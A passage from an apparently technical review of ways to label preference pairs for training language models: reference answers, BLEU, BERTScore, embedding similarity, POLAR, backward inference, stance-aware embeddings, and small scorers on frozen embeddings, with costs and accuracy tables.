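The last row is based on the usual $4 per GPU-hour and the roughly 0.04 seconds per answer that Chang and colleagues measured when scoring one answer at a time. An open reward model is the cheapest option in the table, and its labels matched people's slightly more often than BLEU's did with five references. For general chat in English, where good open reward models exist, it's hard to justify buying references just to label pairs. Using references makes more sense if they already exist or if the developer will reuse them, since one set can serve for every later round on the same prompts and every model trained on those prompts.

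When a paid model writes the references, outputs that resemble its answers win, so its habits become part of the standard. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on references from different models, the average score was 42.4 with Claude's references and 42.9 with o4-mini's, but only 34.6 with Gemini's, almost the same as with no training. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the training setup cut off the model's answers at 512, so the model couldn't match the length of a typical reference. The restrictions on using a commercial model's outputs also apply at least as clearly to a full reference answer as to a label of A or B.

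### An embedding model against a trained comparison

BLEU and BERTScore compare individual words or tokens. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared whole answers, each represented by a single vector from text-embedding-3-large, OpenAI's strongest embedding model. They used this method as a baseline for their own system, POLAR.

POLAR is a reward model that takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer together as input. The first stage of training needs no human labels. It uses three continuations of the same passage, two by one language model and one by another, and POLAR learns to score the pair by the same model higher than a mixed pair. The second stage uses 150,000 examples in which people ranked three answers to a prompt. The best answer serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above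 the worst.

As before, the top-ranked answer to each question was the reference, and the annotator had to pick the second-ranked answer over the third. The table gives the share of pairs each annotator got right, along with the results of Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model that was not given a reference.

| Type of task | Embedding similarity | POLAR, 1.8 billion parameters | Skywork, 27 billion parameters |
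|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 65.5% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| Creative writing | 78.1% | 85.5% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning | 77.8% | 69.2% | 53.9% |
| Science and technology | 72.9% | 79.8% | 54.8% |
| Chat | 71.1% | 75.1% | 72.3% |
| Question answering | 57.1% | 80.3% | 62.0% |
| Following instructions | 50.0% | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Coding | 47.1% | 65.8% | 60.5% |

By the formula for labelling errors, replacing one correctly labelled pair takes about 10 pairs labelled at 65.5% accuracy, but only about 4 at 74.0%. The embedding model's reference was also unusually good, because it was the best available answer to the same question. A developer who asks one model for one reference may not get one as good.

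Its results varied widely between tasks. It was no better than chance at coding and at following instructions, where a small detail can decide which answer is right. Changing one symbol can break a program without moving its vector much, and a 300-word essay has a similar vector to a 200-word one even if the user asked for 200 words. On creative writing it did far better than the 27-billion-parameter reward model, which is surprising for a task with so many good answers.

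The reasoning result deserves less weight. All the other reasoning scores that Dou and colleagues report are multiples of 1/13 (69.2% is 9/13, for example), which suggests that this category has only 13 or 26 questions. The embedding model's 77.8% isn't a possible score with 13 or 26 questions, so it may not have been tested on exactly the same set.

After its first stage of training, which used no human rankings, POLAR scored 66.3% overall, about the same as the embedding model. Learning text similarity alone seems to bring an annotator's score to only about two-thirds on this test, and most of the remaining gain came from human rankings. CLAP showed a similar pattern when researchers trained it on listeners' ratings.

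The difference is easiest to see in one of the paper's examples, which asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The reference reads "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." A larger version of POLAR gave these scores, where higher is better:

| Candidate | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The word 'strawberry' contains 3 'r's. | Yes | −1.3 |
| Spells the word out, counts three and answers 3 | Yes | −6.5 |
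| There are 2 'r's in the word 'strawberry'. | No | −9.5 |

The wrong answer differs from the reference by a single digit, so BLEU would score it well above the correct answer that spells out the word. A general embedding model might do the same. POLAR has learned to give this digit more weight than the wording. Familiar wording still raises its scores, though, since the longer correct answer scored much lower than the short one.

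POLAR also made better use of its references than BLEU did. When Dou and colleagues fine-tuned InternLM3 8B, an open chatbot, on a large set of reference answers, the chatbot's average score over 20 benchmarks stayed at about 56.4. Reinforcement learning with POLAR on the same references raised it to 63.2. Unlike the models that Chang and colleagues trained, the chatbot had already learned to follow instructions, so it probably had less to gain from imitating the references. A scorer that can distinguish important differences from trivial ones is more useful at that stage.

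### Working back from the answer to the question

The question alone is a poor substitute for a reference answer because a good and a bad answer may be equally similar to it. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a small language model to predict the instruction from the answer alone. The score is the similarity between the predicted instruction and the real one. If someone asks which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is about pandas, the predicted instruction is likely to mention China, which lowers the score.

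The method measures similarity by word overlap, calculating precision, recall and F1 much as BERTScore does but counting only exact word matches. Wang and colleagues also tried embedding similarity, which did worse. An embedding model places "New York City" and "Los Angeles" close together because both are large American cities, but an answer about one doesn't help someone who asked about the other. The two names share no words, so their word overlap is zero.

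Word overlap doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the instruction is "Plan a weekend in New York City". The guess "Plan a weekend in Los Angeles" shares four words with it and gets an F1 of 0.62. "Suggest a two-day New York City itinerary" also shares four words but is one word longer, so it gets 0.57 even though it names the right city. The method works better than in this example because the same model writes all the guesses in much the same style, so their wording differs less by accident.

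Wang and colleagues tested 13 small models on RewardBench 2, where an annotator must pick the best of four answers and chance is 25%. Averaged over all the tasks, backward inference picked the best answer 34.5% of the time, while the best method of using the same models as judges did so only 21.0% of the time. The paper reports an average improvement of 79.6% over judging, but this is a relative gain over judges that did worse than random guessing.

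More than half of the improvement came from questions that test whether an answer stays on topic, where backward inference scored 59.6%. It scored 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on maths and 23.3% on precise instructions, all close to chance. The method detects when an answer belongs to a different question, but rarely detects whether an answer to the right question is correct. It also can't handle one-word answers, which don't contain enough information to reconstruct a question, or cases where the model should refuse.

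Training with backward inference gave modest gains. Wang and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B, an open reasoning model, with GRPO, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the annotator. The average over five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 63.5 when Qwen3 acted as a judge and to 64.6 when it used backward inference. Backward inference takes more compute than an embedding model because the annotator has to write an instruction for every answer. A developer who can afford a larger judge probably doesn't need this method.

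### BERTScore and a judge on the same task

Unlike these studies, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* trains a model with DPO on pairs labelled by similarity and then repeats the training with a judge's labels. Its task is to reconstruct a short text from the internal state of a language model that has just read it. The original text is a perfect and free reference, so if similarity can replace a judge on any task, it should be able to on this one.

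For each text, the model being trained wrote several reconstructions, and an annotator picked the chosen and rejected outputs. The judge, Qwen3-32B, read only the reconstruction, answered one question about the text's gist and one about a detail, and then graded its answers against the original. Training on the judge's labels raised the gist and detail scores, while training on a similar number of pairs labelled by BERTScore slightly lowered them. Even the reconstructions' BERTScore barely changed after training on BERTScore's labels.

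The paper also tries another automatic annotator, which extracts only the proper nouns and numbers from the answer and the reference answer and calculates the F1 of their overlap. The next table shows the effect of one round of DPO on Qwen3 4B with different labels.

| Source of the labels | Gist | Detail | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| Overlap of names and numbers | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
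| Judge (gist and detail) | 0.341 | 0.417 | 0.211 |
| Judge and overlap combined | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |

The overlap labels barely changed any of the scores, even the one they were designed to improve. The judge's labels raised the gist score by about a third and the detail score by about a quarter, but the reconstructions then contained fewer of the right names and numbers.

One likely reason for BERTScore's failure is that it gives each token the same weight. Suppose a reconstruction of a 20-token text is perfect except for a wrong year. If the two years have a cosine of 0.8, its recall is 0.99. Another reconstruction has every fact right but uses five harmless synonyms, each with a cosine of 0.9, so its recall is 0.975. BERTScore therefore ranks the one with the wrong year higher. The model had also learned to reproduce the originals word by word before DPO began. BERTScore's labels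 mostly repeated that training, whereas the labels from the judge's questions carried information about which parts of a text matter.

This comparison favours the judge, because Qwen3-32B both labelled the training pairs and produced the gist and detail scores. Separate checks on a Llama 3.1 8B model, trained for four rounds with the combined labels, gave mixed results. GPT-4.1 mini, a different judge, rated the reconstructions as conveying the purpose of a harmful request more often than before (0.77 against 0.64) and the main complaint in a medical note more often (0.51 against 0.38). But when simple rules were used to check the patient's age and sex, the share of correct ages fell from 0.49 to 0.27, and the share of correct sexes fell from 0.96 to 0.70, a level a model can reach by guessing without the text.

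Training on the judge's labels also made this model's reconstructions more repetitive. The share consisting largely of repeated phrases rose from under 1% before DPO to 28% after four rounds. The judge only checked whether it could answer two questions, so nothing in its task penalized repetition. The gain in gist is probably real, since a second judge confirmed it, but the improvement in the main scores overstates how much better the texts became.

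### Which tasks suit a reference

The results don't show that similarity works better when a question has one right answer than when it has many. Chang and colleagues found BLEU particularly weak on maths, where most questions have one right answer, and close to the reward models on writing, where few do. The embedding model that Dou and colleagues tested also worked best on creative writing. BERTScore's labels didn't help at all on text reconstruction, which has only one right answer.

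Having a single right answer helps only if the score depends on whether the output contains it. In a maths solution or a dated fact, the part that matters may be one token, but a similarity score reflects the whole text. If the answer is short and has a fixed form, a program can extract it and compare it exactly, which takes less compute and is more reliable than using an embedding. If correct answers take many forms, a judge that sees the reference is safer. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, giving GPT-4 a reference solution greatly reduced its mistakes in grading maths problems.

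Embeddings should have an advantage over BLEU on close paraphrases. Good translations or short summaries of the same text have to convey much the same content, and an embedding model can match that content even when the wording differs. Similarity to the reference can then identify an output that leaves out half the content or adds something unrelated. It is unreliable when the two outputs being compared cover the same content and one gets a name, a number or a "not" wrong.

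Scoring against a reference can still work for tasks with many good answers, provided that the bad answers are obviously bad. A poem in the wrong language or a letter that ignores half the instructions will differ from almost any good reference. Several references help because a good answer is then more likely to resemble one of them. Training on a single reference per prompt didn't make the models noticeably less creative. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B scored 66.7 after training with BLEU and 67.2 after training with the reward model.

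The size of the difference between the two outputs therefore matters more than the number of good answers. This is awkward for DPO because developers often sample both outputs from the same model, and the outputs become closer in quality as the model improves. Similarity to a reference is most useful early in training, when many outputs are clearly off topic, incomplete or badly formatted. Once the model avoids these mistakes, the annotator has to be able to tell which of two similar answers is right.

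## Opinions: similarity of topic and agreement in view

People who disagree about abortion or the minimum wage often use much the same words, so a statement can closely resemble a person's own text and still express a view that the person rejects. This makes opinions a hard test for an embedding model. Blair and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity can predict which of two statements someone will prefer, given only a text that person wrote.

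The task has the same form as labelling a preference pair against a reference answer. The person's own text is the reference, and the statement closer to it is the predicted choice.

### Votes from 11 discussions

The data come from Polis, Remesh and a group of surveys. Polis and Remesh are online platforms where participants write statements and vote on one another's. In the surveys, people wrote down their views and then rated a few AI-written statements from 0 to 6.

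| Source | Topics | Participants | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Abortion (two surveys), chatbot personalisation | 300 | 21 |
| Remesh | Campus protests, foreign intervention, right to assemble | 882 | 3,049 |
| Polis | Five conversations, including Brexit and a $15 minimum wage in Seattle | 280 | 888 |

Each test item is a triplet containing a participant's text, a statement the participant liked more and one they liked less. Random guessing would score 50%. One Polis conversation supplies 93% of the 1.46 million triplets, so the averages below give all 11 datasets equal weight. The other four Polis conversations have only 11 to 19 participants each, so their individual results are uncertain.

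Blair and colleagues compared 25 embedding models, seven of them paid services from OpenAI and Voyage AI. The most accurate was an open model, sentence-T5-XL, which averaged 65.2%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which Dou and colleagues also tested on chatbot answers, reached 62.9%, and the weakest model reached 52.7%. Accuracy varied a lot between topics. Sentence-T5-XL was right on 81.1% of triplets in one abortion survey but only 55.5% in a conversation about Canadian electoral reform.

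Two of the models accept instructions, but asking them for statements with the same stance and values made no real difference. One scored 53.8% with either this instruction or its usual one for web search. The other scored 52.7% with this instruction and 52.8% with its usual one.

### How wording can outweigh stance

The similarity scores contain some information about preferences. When the researchers sorted statements into five groups by their similarity to a participant's text, participants approved of the closest group 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant one. But this could be because people who share a view also tend to share vocabulary.

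To separate the two explanations, Blair and colleagues split each vector into two parts. On any one topic, they assume, a few directions in the vector space carry stance, and the many remaining directions carry topic, wording and style, which they call "nuisance". Let $a$ be the vector of the participant's text, $p$ that of the preferred statement and $n$ that of the other, all scaled to length 1. The subscripts $S$ and $N$ mark the stance and nuisance parts. These parts are at right angles, so products between them are zero, and the difference between the two cosines is

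$$\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n) = \underbrace{a_S \cdot (p_S - n_S)}_{\text{stance margin}} + \underbrace{a_N \cdot (p_N - n_N)}_{\text{nuisance margin}}$$

The prediction is correct if the sum of the stance margin and the nuisance margin is positive. Cosine similarity gives both margins the same weight, so a large nuisance margin can outweigh the stance margin. Anything the two statements have in common cancels out. If both are equally about abortion, the topic doesn't affect the prediction, but differences in wording and emphasis still do.

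In the following invented example, the first number in each vector represents stance and the other two represent wording. All three vectors have length 7, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 49.

| Text | Vector | Stance product | Wording product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own text | (2, 3, 6) | – | – | – |
| Agrees, in other words | (2, 6, 3) | 4 | 36 | 40/49 ≈ 0.82 |
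| Disagrees, in the same words | (−2, 3, 6) | −4 | 45 | 41/49 ≈ 0.84 |

The stance margin is (4 + 4)/49, or about 0.16 in favour of the agreeing statement. The nuisance margin is (36 − 45)/49, or about −0.18. The total is about −0.02, so the prediction wrongly favours the opposed statement. If the agreeing statement had used the participant's words and the opposed one hadn't, both margins would have been positive and the prediction would have been right, but partly because of the shared wording.

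*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives much the same split for embeddings used to measure qualities such as novelty. If the nuisance part of the vectors is much longer than the part of interest, a high cosine mostly means that two texts share a topic.

### Tests that set wording against stance

Blair and colleagues then built 875 "hard triplets" in which the two margins should conflict. GPT-4o rewrote participants' real texts, once with nearly the same words but the opposite stance, and once with the same stance in different words. The "legal" and "illegal" statements quoted earlier come from one of these triplets.

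Sentence-T5-XL picked the agreeing version 48.3% of the time. Three other widely used open models did far worse: e5-large-v2 at 26.7%, all-mpnet-base at 8.2% and BGE-large at 6.3%. The same three had scored 58% to 60% on real votes. Blair and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent ability to predict preferences comes almost entirely from wording that correlates with stance.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The 6.3% score shows that wording outweighs stance when they conflict, but the vectors may still contain plenty of information about stance. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared reversed instructions with faithful paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original. With the two best of nine model configurations, the probability that a random paraphrase scored higher than a random reversal was 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. When Frias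 compared closely worded reversals with freely worded paraphrases, every reversal outscored every paraphrase in 13 of 18 comparisons. These experiments used only ten original texts per task, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that embedding models can often detect a reversal when its wording is no closer to the original than the paraphrase's.

Wording causes errors in more ordinary uses too. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested embedding models on finding arguments that support or attack a claim, with the desired side stated in the instruction. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest Qwen3 text model described earlier, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Adding the matching reranker reduced this only to 38.5%.

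### Fine-tuning on hard triplets

The first remedy is to train the embedding model on triplets in which the text with similar wording is the wrong answer. Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. GPT-4o rewrote a sample of these opinions in the same two ways as before. The training loss for a triplet is $-\log\sigma(\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n))$, which has the same form as the DPO loss but uses the difference between two cosines.

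We can see why this helps by multiplying the nuisance margin by a weight $\lambda$, which is 1 for ordinary cosine similarity. In the invented example, a weight of 0.5 changes the total from −0.02 to (8 − 4.5)/49, or about +0.07, so the agreeing statement scores higher. More generally, Blair and colleagues prove for a simplified scorer that if the nuisance margin favours the wrong statement on average when the stance parts are held fixed, any weight from 0 to just below 1 gives a lower expected loss than a weight of 1.

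The best model needed only 750 triplets and less than 20 minutes on one A100 GPU, which costs about $1.30 at $4 per hour.

| Model | Real votes, before | Real votes, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

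The gains on hard triplets are large, but the same prompt produced both the training and the test triplets, so the real votes are the better test. The gain on those votes was at most 3.4 points. Sentence-T5-XL's predictions became more accurate for 52% of the test participants and less accurate for 31%.

Training used no votes from the 11 discussions, although the researchers apparently used some of them to choose settings such as the learning rate. The improvement therefore carries over to topics on which the developer has no labels. The training data doesn't need to be perfect either. Swapping the right and wrong statements in 10% of the training triplets left accuracy on real votes almost unchanged at 68.5%, and swapping 30% lowered it to 67.8%. Rewrites from the cheaper GPT-4o-mini worked nearly as well as those from GPT-4o.

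Too much of this training can make the model give too little weight to topic. Blair and colleagues stopped after 46 steps because more training would have given shared wording a negative weight. Sparacino and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced the share of wrong-side arguments retrieved by Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 39.7% to 2%, but on another test set, the share of arguments that took the requested side on a different topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. They call this related problem "topical collapse" and found that more varied training data could reduce it in sufficiently powerful models.

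### A projection for each topic

If some participants have already voted on a topic, a developer can leave the embedding model unchanged and learn which directions carry stance. Sentence-T5-XL's vectors have 768 numbers, according to the model card for Sentence Transformers' *sentence-t5-xl*. Blair and colleagues used votes to learn a matrix $L$ that reduces each vector to 20 numbers, and scored a statement $x$ for a participant with text $a$ as

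$$\text{score} = -\lVert L^{\top}a - L^{\top}x \rVert^2$$

so the statement nearest to the participant in the smaller space wins. In the invented example, an ideal projection would keep only the first number. The participant and the agreeing statement would both be at 2 and the opposed statement at −2, so the wording could no longer affect the result.

The table compares the methods on real votes. The last column uses the earlier formula for labelling errors.

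| Method, all with sentence-T5-XL | Labelled triplets from the topic | Accuracy | Pairs needed to replace one correctly labelled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0 | 65.2% | 10.8 |
| Fine-tuned cosine | 0 | 68.6% | 7.2 |
| Projection | About 50 | About 69% | About 7 |
| Projection | About 1,000 or more | 77.6% | 3.3 |

The projection also reached 81.1% on the hard triplets, though it wasn't trained on any. Since it only recombines the numbers in the original vectors, the unmodified model must already have encoded a lot about stance. Fitting the projection to the fine-tuned model barely changed accuracy on real votes (78.0%) but raised accuracy on hard triplets to 87.4%.

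Some of the gain might come from learning which statements are popular. The researchers split the data by participant, so a projection could be tested on the same statements it was trained on, with votes from different people. This matters most in the surveys, which have only five to ten statements each. A baseline that ignored the participant's text and always picked the more popular statement would show how much of the 77.6% depends on information about the individual.

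Blair and colleagues fitted a separate projection for each dataset and did not report testing any of them on another topic. A projection fitted on one topic probably wouldn't work well on another, because the directions that separate the two sides on abortion may not separate the two sides on electoral reform. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) used a simpler adjustment, learning a weight for each number in the vector from sentences with simple negations. The weights transferred to a harder test that also included antonyms and double negatives, where they improved performance by 2.4% on average. But negation works the same way on every topic, and political stance may not.

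More labels or a better projection wouldn't remove every error. GPT-4o classified 913 of the fine-tuned model's mistakes and attributed 61% to surface similarity, but it attributed 20.5% to participants' texts that contained too little information. A text may also misrepresent its author's view. Polis assumes that people support the statements they submit. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) used people's other votes to predict their stance on their own statements, and it predicted disagreement in 18.5% of the 6,980 cases with enough data. The true share could be lower because these predictions contain errors, but some people probably submitted statements to raise a point for others to vote on.

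### From opinions to chatbot answers

The split between stance and nuisance also applies when a developer scores chatbot answers against a reference, with correctness in place of stance. Frias tested a component of LlamaIndex, a popular software library, that accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to a reference is at least 0.8. Depending on the embedding model, the component accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, and it accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. A fixed cut-off makes the problem worse, but an annotator that only compares two answers doesn't need a cut-off.

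The accuracies on opinions are a poor guide to how often an embedding model would label chatbot answers correctly. Agreement depends on the person, so supporters and opponents of a law should produce opposite labels for the same pair, whereas a wrong date in an answer is wrong for everyone. Blair and colleagues also didn't train a language model on the predicted preferences, so their results don't show whether labels that are right 69% or 78% of the time would improve one.

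Hard triplets are also more extreme than most preference pairs. A model sampled twice will rarely give one answer that nearly copies the reference but reaches the opposite conclusion, and another that is correct but worded entirely differently. Yes/no questions are the most likely exception, because two answers can share most of their reasoning and differ in a single "not".

A developer could adapt the fine-tuning method by writing two versions of each reference answer, one with a fact changed and one correct but reworded. The caption scorer that was trained on copies with one detail changed is an encouraging precedent. An embedding model tuned on political opinions might not get better at detecting wrong dates or broken code, so the triplets should contain the kinds of mistake the developer wants to catch.

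The opinion results apply most directly to chatbots that adapt to individual users. A user's past writing could be the reference for labelling answers to them, and about 50 labelled comparisons on a topic would be enough to match the fine-tuned model. For a general chatbot, using one person's text as the reference on a contested question would favour answers that agree with that person.

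## Using embeddings to need fewer labels

The projections that predicted people's opinions on a single topic needed some real votes for training, but after that each prediction cost almost nothing. Embeddings can similarly reduce the number of other expensive labels a developer needs, though a person or an AI judge still has to decide which outputs are better in some cases.

The savings depend mainly on the annotator. The next table assumes that a human comparison costs 50 cents and that, as in the earlier example, an AI judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100 per pair.

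| Annotator | 100,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,000 | $100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $29 | $3 |

Using a tenth of the labels saves $45,000 when people do the labelling, but only $26 when the open judge does. These methods are therefore worth using mostly for labels from people, for instance when no judge is reliable enough on the task.

### A small scorer on frozen embeddings

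A developer can run each output through a language model once, store the vector, and train a small reward model on the stored vectors. The language model is "frozen", meaning that its own weights don't change. In the simplest version, the scorer multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. With $u$ for the list of weights, and $e_w$ and $e_l$ for the vectors of the chosen and rejected outputs, the Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is

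$$\ell = -\log \sigma(u \cdot d), \qquad d = e_w - e_l$$

This is the DPO loss with a different score inside it. Each training step changes the weights by

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(u \cdot d)\big)\, d$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, so the weights move towards whatever distinguishes the chosen output from the rejected one.

In the earlier example, the answer about scattering had the vector (1, 2, 2) and the answer about the sea had (4, −2, 4), so $d$ is (−3, 4, −2). If all the weights start at zero, the loss is 0.69. One step with $\eta$ = 0.1 gives weights of (−0.15, 0.2, −0.1). The true answer now scores 0.05 and the false one −1.4, and the loss falls to 0.21.

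Sun and colleagues tested somewhat larger scorers, a three-layer neural network and a set of decision trees, on prompts from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Three open language models each wrote ten answers to every prompt, and an existing reward model labelled randomly drawn pairs. The researchers added noise that made about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of the labels wrong, mostly for pairs with similar scores. They trained on 500 to 10,000 pairs and compared the small scorers with two reward models made by training the language models themselves, GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. Gemma 2B also supplied the vectors for the small scorers. They trained it with LoRA, which doesn't adjust all of a model's weights.

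The small scorers beat the GPT-2 model in every condition. On harmlessness, they did as well as the trained Gemma model. On helpfulness, they did worse, and Gemma's lead grew as the labels became more numerous and more accurate. When labels were scarce or very noisy, the small scorers were comparable to Gemma and sometimes better.

A separate experiment on human labels gives similar results. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) trained reward models on only 1,000 labelled pairs and used each to pick the best of 16 answers. A larger reward model, Skywork, then scored the picks. On Anthropic's data, the picks of a small scorer using frozen vectors from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.43, against 1.49 for those of a fully trained Llama. On summaries of Reddit posts, the small scorer's picks averaged higher, at 0.78 against 0.69.

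Training the neural network on 10,000 pairs took 28 seconds on a CPU, while training Gemma took 79 minutes on an older GPU. For a single run, that saves only a few dollars. The speed matters more to someone comparing many versions. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained and tested 12,000 scorers on one CPU server in less than a day. A developer who has full labels and needs only one good reward model should probably train Gemma, even though it takes longer.

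### Random errors and systematic bias

According to the earlier formula for random labelling errors, 10,000 pairs with 45% wrong labels are about as useful as 100 correctly labelled pairs. The formula underestimates how useful the labels were in these experiments, because most errors were on nearly tied pairs and the labels on clear pairs were more reliable.

A large reward model can also memorise its training data, including the mistakes. A linear scorer on Gemma's vectors has only 2,048 weights and generally can't fit 10,000 arbitrary labels, so training finds a rule that fits most of the pairs. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because with 500 pairs the linear scorer has more weights than pairs and could fit every label, and the neural network has nearly 600,000 parameters. The frozen vectors probably help too. Two answers with almost the same vector get almost the same score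 unless the weights become very large, which a developer can prevent by penalising large weights or stopping training early.

A small scorer has no such protection against annotator bias. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for quality and one for length. An annotator who cares only about quality would weight them (1, 0), but the actual annotator also likes long answers and weights them (1, 0.5). The scorer learns (1, 0.5) because those weights best predict the labels. An answer that is one unit worse but three units longer than its rival then scores 0.5 higher.

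Sun and colleagues found that averaging the scores of ten scorers improved the results, except when only about 5% of the labels were wrong. This is what we would expect, since averaging removes errors that differ between scorers. But if all ten learn from an annotator who likes long answers, their average will favour long answers too. The experiments couldn't reveal such a bias, because the same reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the scorers. If it overrated long answers, a scorer that did the same would look accurate.

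### Making extra pairs without writing text

The usual way to enlarge a small preference dataset is to have a language model write more answers and an annotator label them. Tao and colleagues skip the text and create new vectors directly:

1. Llama 3.1 8B turns each chosen and rejected output into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each vector to 16 numbers and reconstruct the original from them. An extra term in its loss pushes chosen and rejected outputs apart.
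3. A program adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible results and expands them back to full vectors.
4. The new vectors inherit the label of the output they came from. The program pairs chosen vectors with rejected ones and trains a small scorer on the old and new pairs together.

The next table shows the average Skywork score of the best of 16 answers on Anthropic's data, with the original 1,000 pairs and with four or eight times as many.

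| Method | Original | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scorer, new text | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| Fully trained Llama 3.1 8B, new text | 1.49 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Small scorer, noise added straight to the vectors | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Small scorer, autoencoder | 1.43 | 1.94 | 2.20 |

The autoencoder's pairs helped more than new text did, even though a reward model trained on over 100,000 labelled pairs annotated the new text. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on answers picked by the different scorers. GPT-4 preferred the version based on the autoencoder's pairs to the version based on new text in 61% of comparisons. No human compared the answers, so both results depend on automatic evaluators.

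The paper's generator is 16,000 times smaller than the language model it replaces, but this saves only about $19. The whole procedure took 0.4 hours on an A100 instead of 5.2, at $4 per GPU-hour. Needing fewer human labels would be more valuable, if 1,000 of them plus synthetic pairs can match the results of several thousand.

The new pairs add no information about what people prefer, so they probably help by teaching the scorer to give similar outputs similar scores. The noise has to follow the ways real outputs differ, which would explain why adding it directly to the vectors did so little. The amount of noise also matters. The score at four times the data fell to 1.63 with a tenth of the usual noise variance, and to 1.51 with a hundred times the usual variance.

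All of this assumes that a small move in vector space doesn't reverse a preference. Tao and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal scorer $r$. In simplified form, if its score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and each new vector $\hat{e}$ is within distance $\delta$ of its original, then

$$r(\hat{e}_w) - r(\hat{e}_l) \;\ge\; r(e_w) - r(e_l) - 2L\delta$$

With $L$ = 2 and $\delta$ = 0.2, a pair whose original gap was 1 keeps a gap of at least 0.2, so the inherited label still holds. A pair with an original gap of 0.5 could end up at −0.3, which would make the label wrong. The method is therefore least reliable on pairs with small gaps.

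The proof also concerns the best scorer that can be built on these vectors, not human judgement. If two answers differ by a "not" and have almost the same vector, people may strongly prefer one while even the best scorer gives both almost the same score. And when a person has mislabelled a pair, the procedure copies the mistake into every new pair it makes from that one. Nobody can catch these errors by reading the new pairs, because they are vectors with no text.

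### Choosing which pairs to label

Embeddings can also help before labelling starts. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) selects pairs of dissimilar answers, on the theory that annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is obvious. It uses the model to be trained to embed each answer without its prompt, then picks the two answers with the lowest cosine similarity. Similarities between answers hardly changed during DPO in the paper's checks, so the developer can choose all the pairs before training.

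The paper claims that this saves up to 65% of annotators' work. The figure comes from an experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has one pair of answers per prompt and already has human labels. The researchers sorted the pairs by similarity and trained three small language models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on the dissimilar half, the similar half or a random half, each with about 21,000 pairs. They plotted the average margin on test pairs, which is how much more training raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The models trained on the dissimilar half needed 28% to 65% fewer pairs to reach the same margin as those trained on the random half.

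Nobody measured annotators' time, and no annotator labelled fewer pairs. The margin is also a poor measure of quality. If a model has margins of 1 and −1 on two test pairs, increasing the first to 5 raises the average margin from 0 to 2, but the model still ranks the second pair wrongly.

The finished models give weaker evidence. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 100 prompts with the same model's answers before DPO. Training on the dissimilar half gave a higher win rate than training on the random half in all six comparisons, but only by one to five percentage points. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about seven points. (The paper gives 0.74, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) A small benefit is plausible because all six results favour the dissimilar half, but they don't support a saving of 65%.

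Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on Reddit questions with three answers each, which is closer to how a developer would use it. Picking the least similar pair of answers gave slightly better margins than picking at random (3.28 against 3.18 for Llama 2 7B). But when GPT-4 judged the resulting models, the one trained on the least similar pairs lost most often. The best results came from a compromise, sorting the answers into two clusters and taking the most typical answer from each.

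The reason for avoiding similar pairs seems sound. When GPT-4 relabelled 200 pairs from each group, it agreed with the original labels least often on the similar ones. Suppose 90% of the labels on dissimilar pairs are correct, but only 70% on similar pairs. A similar pair is then worth a quarter as much as a dissimilar one by the earlier formula, unless a correct label on it teaches the model more.

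In captioning experiments by Qiu and colleagues, where the labels didn't come from CLIP, the pairs with the smallest CLIP gaps were the most useful on one benchmark. A developer might therefore do better to get second opinions on difficult pairs than to throw them out.

Dropping pairs of similar answers is especially risky when the embedding misses the difference that matters, such as a "not", a date or one line of code, because it would tend to remove those pairs from the training data. Selecting the pairs a scorer is most uncertain about would be more likely to send them to an annotator. Dissimilar answers can also be equally good, in which case the label mostly records one person's taste.

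### Reading a judge's internal states

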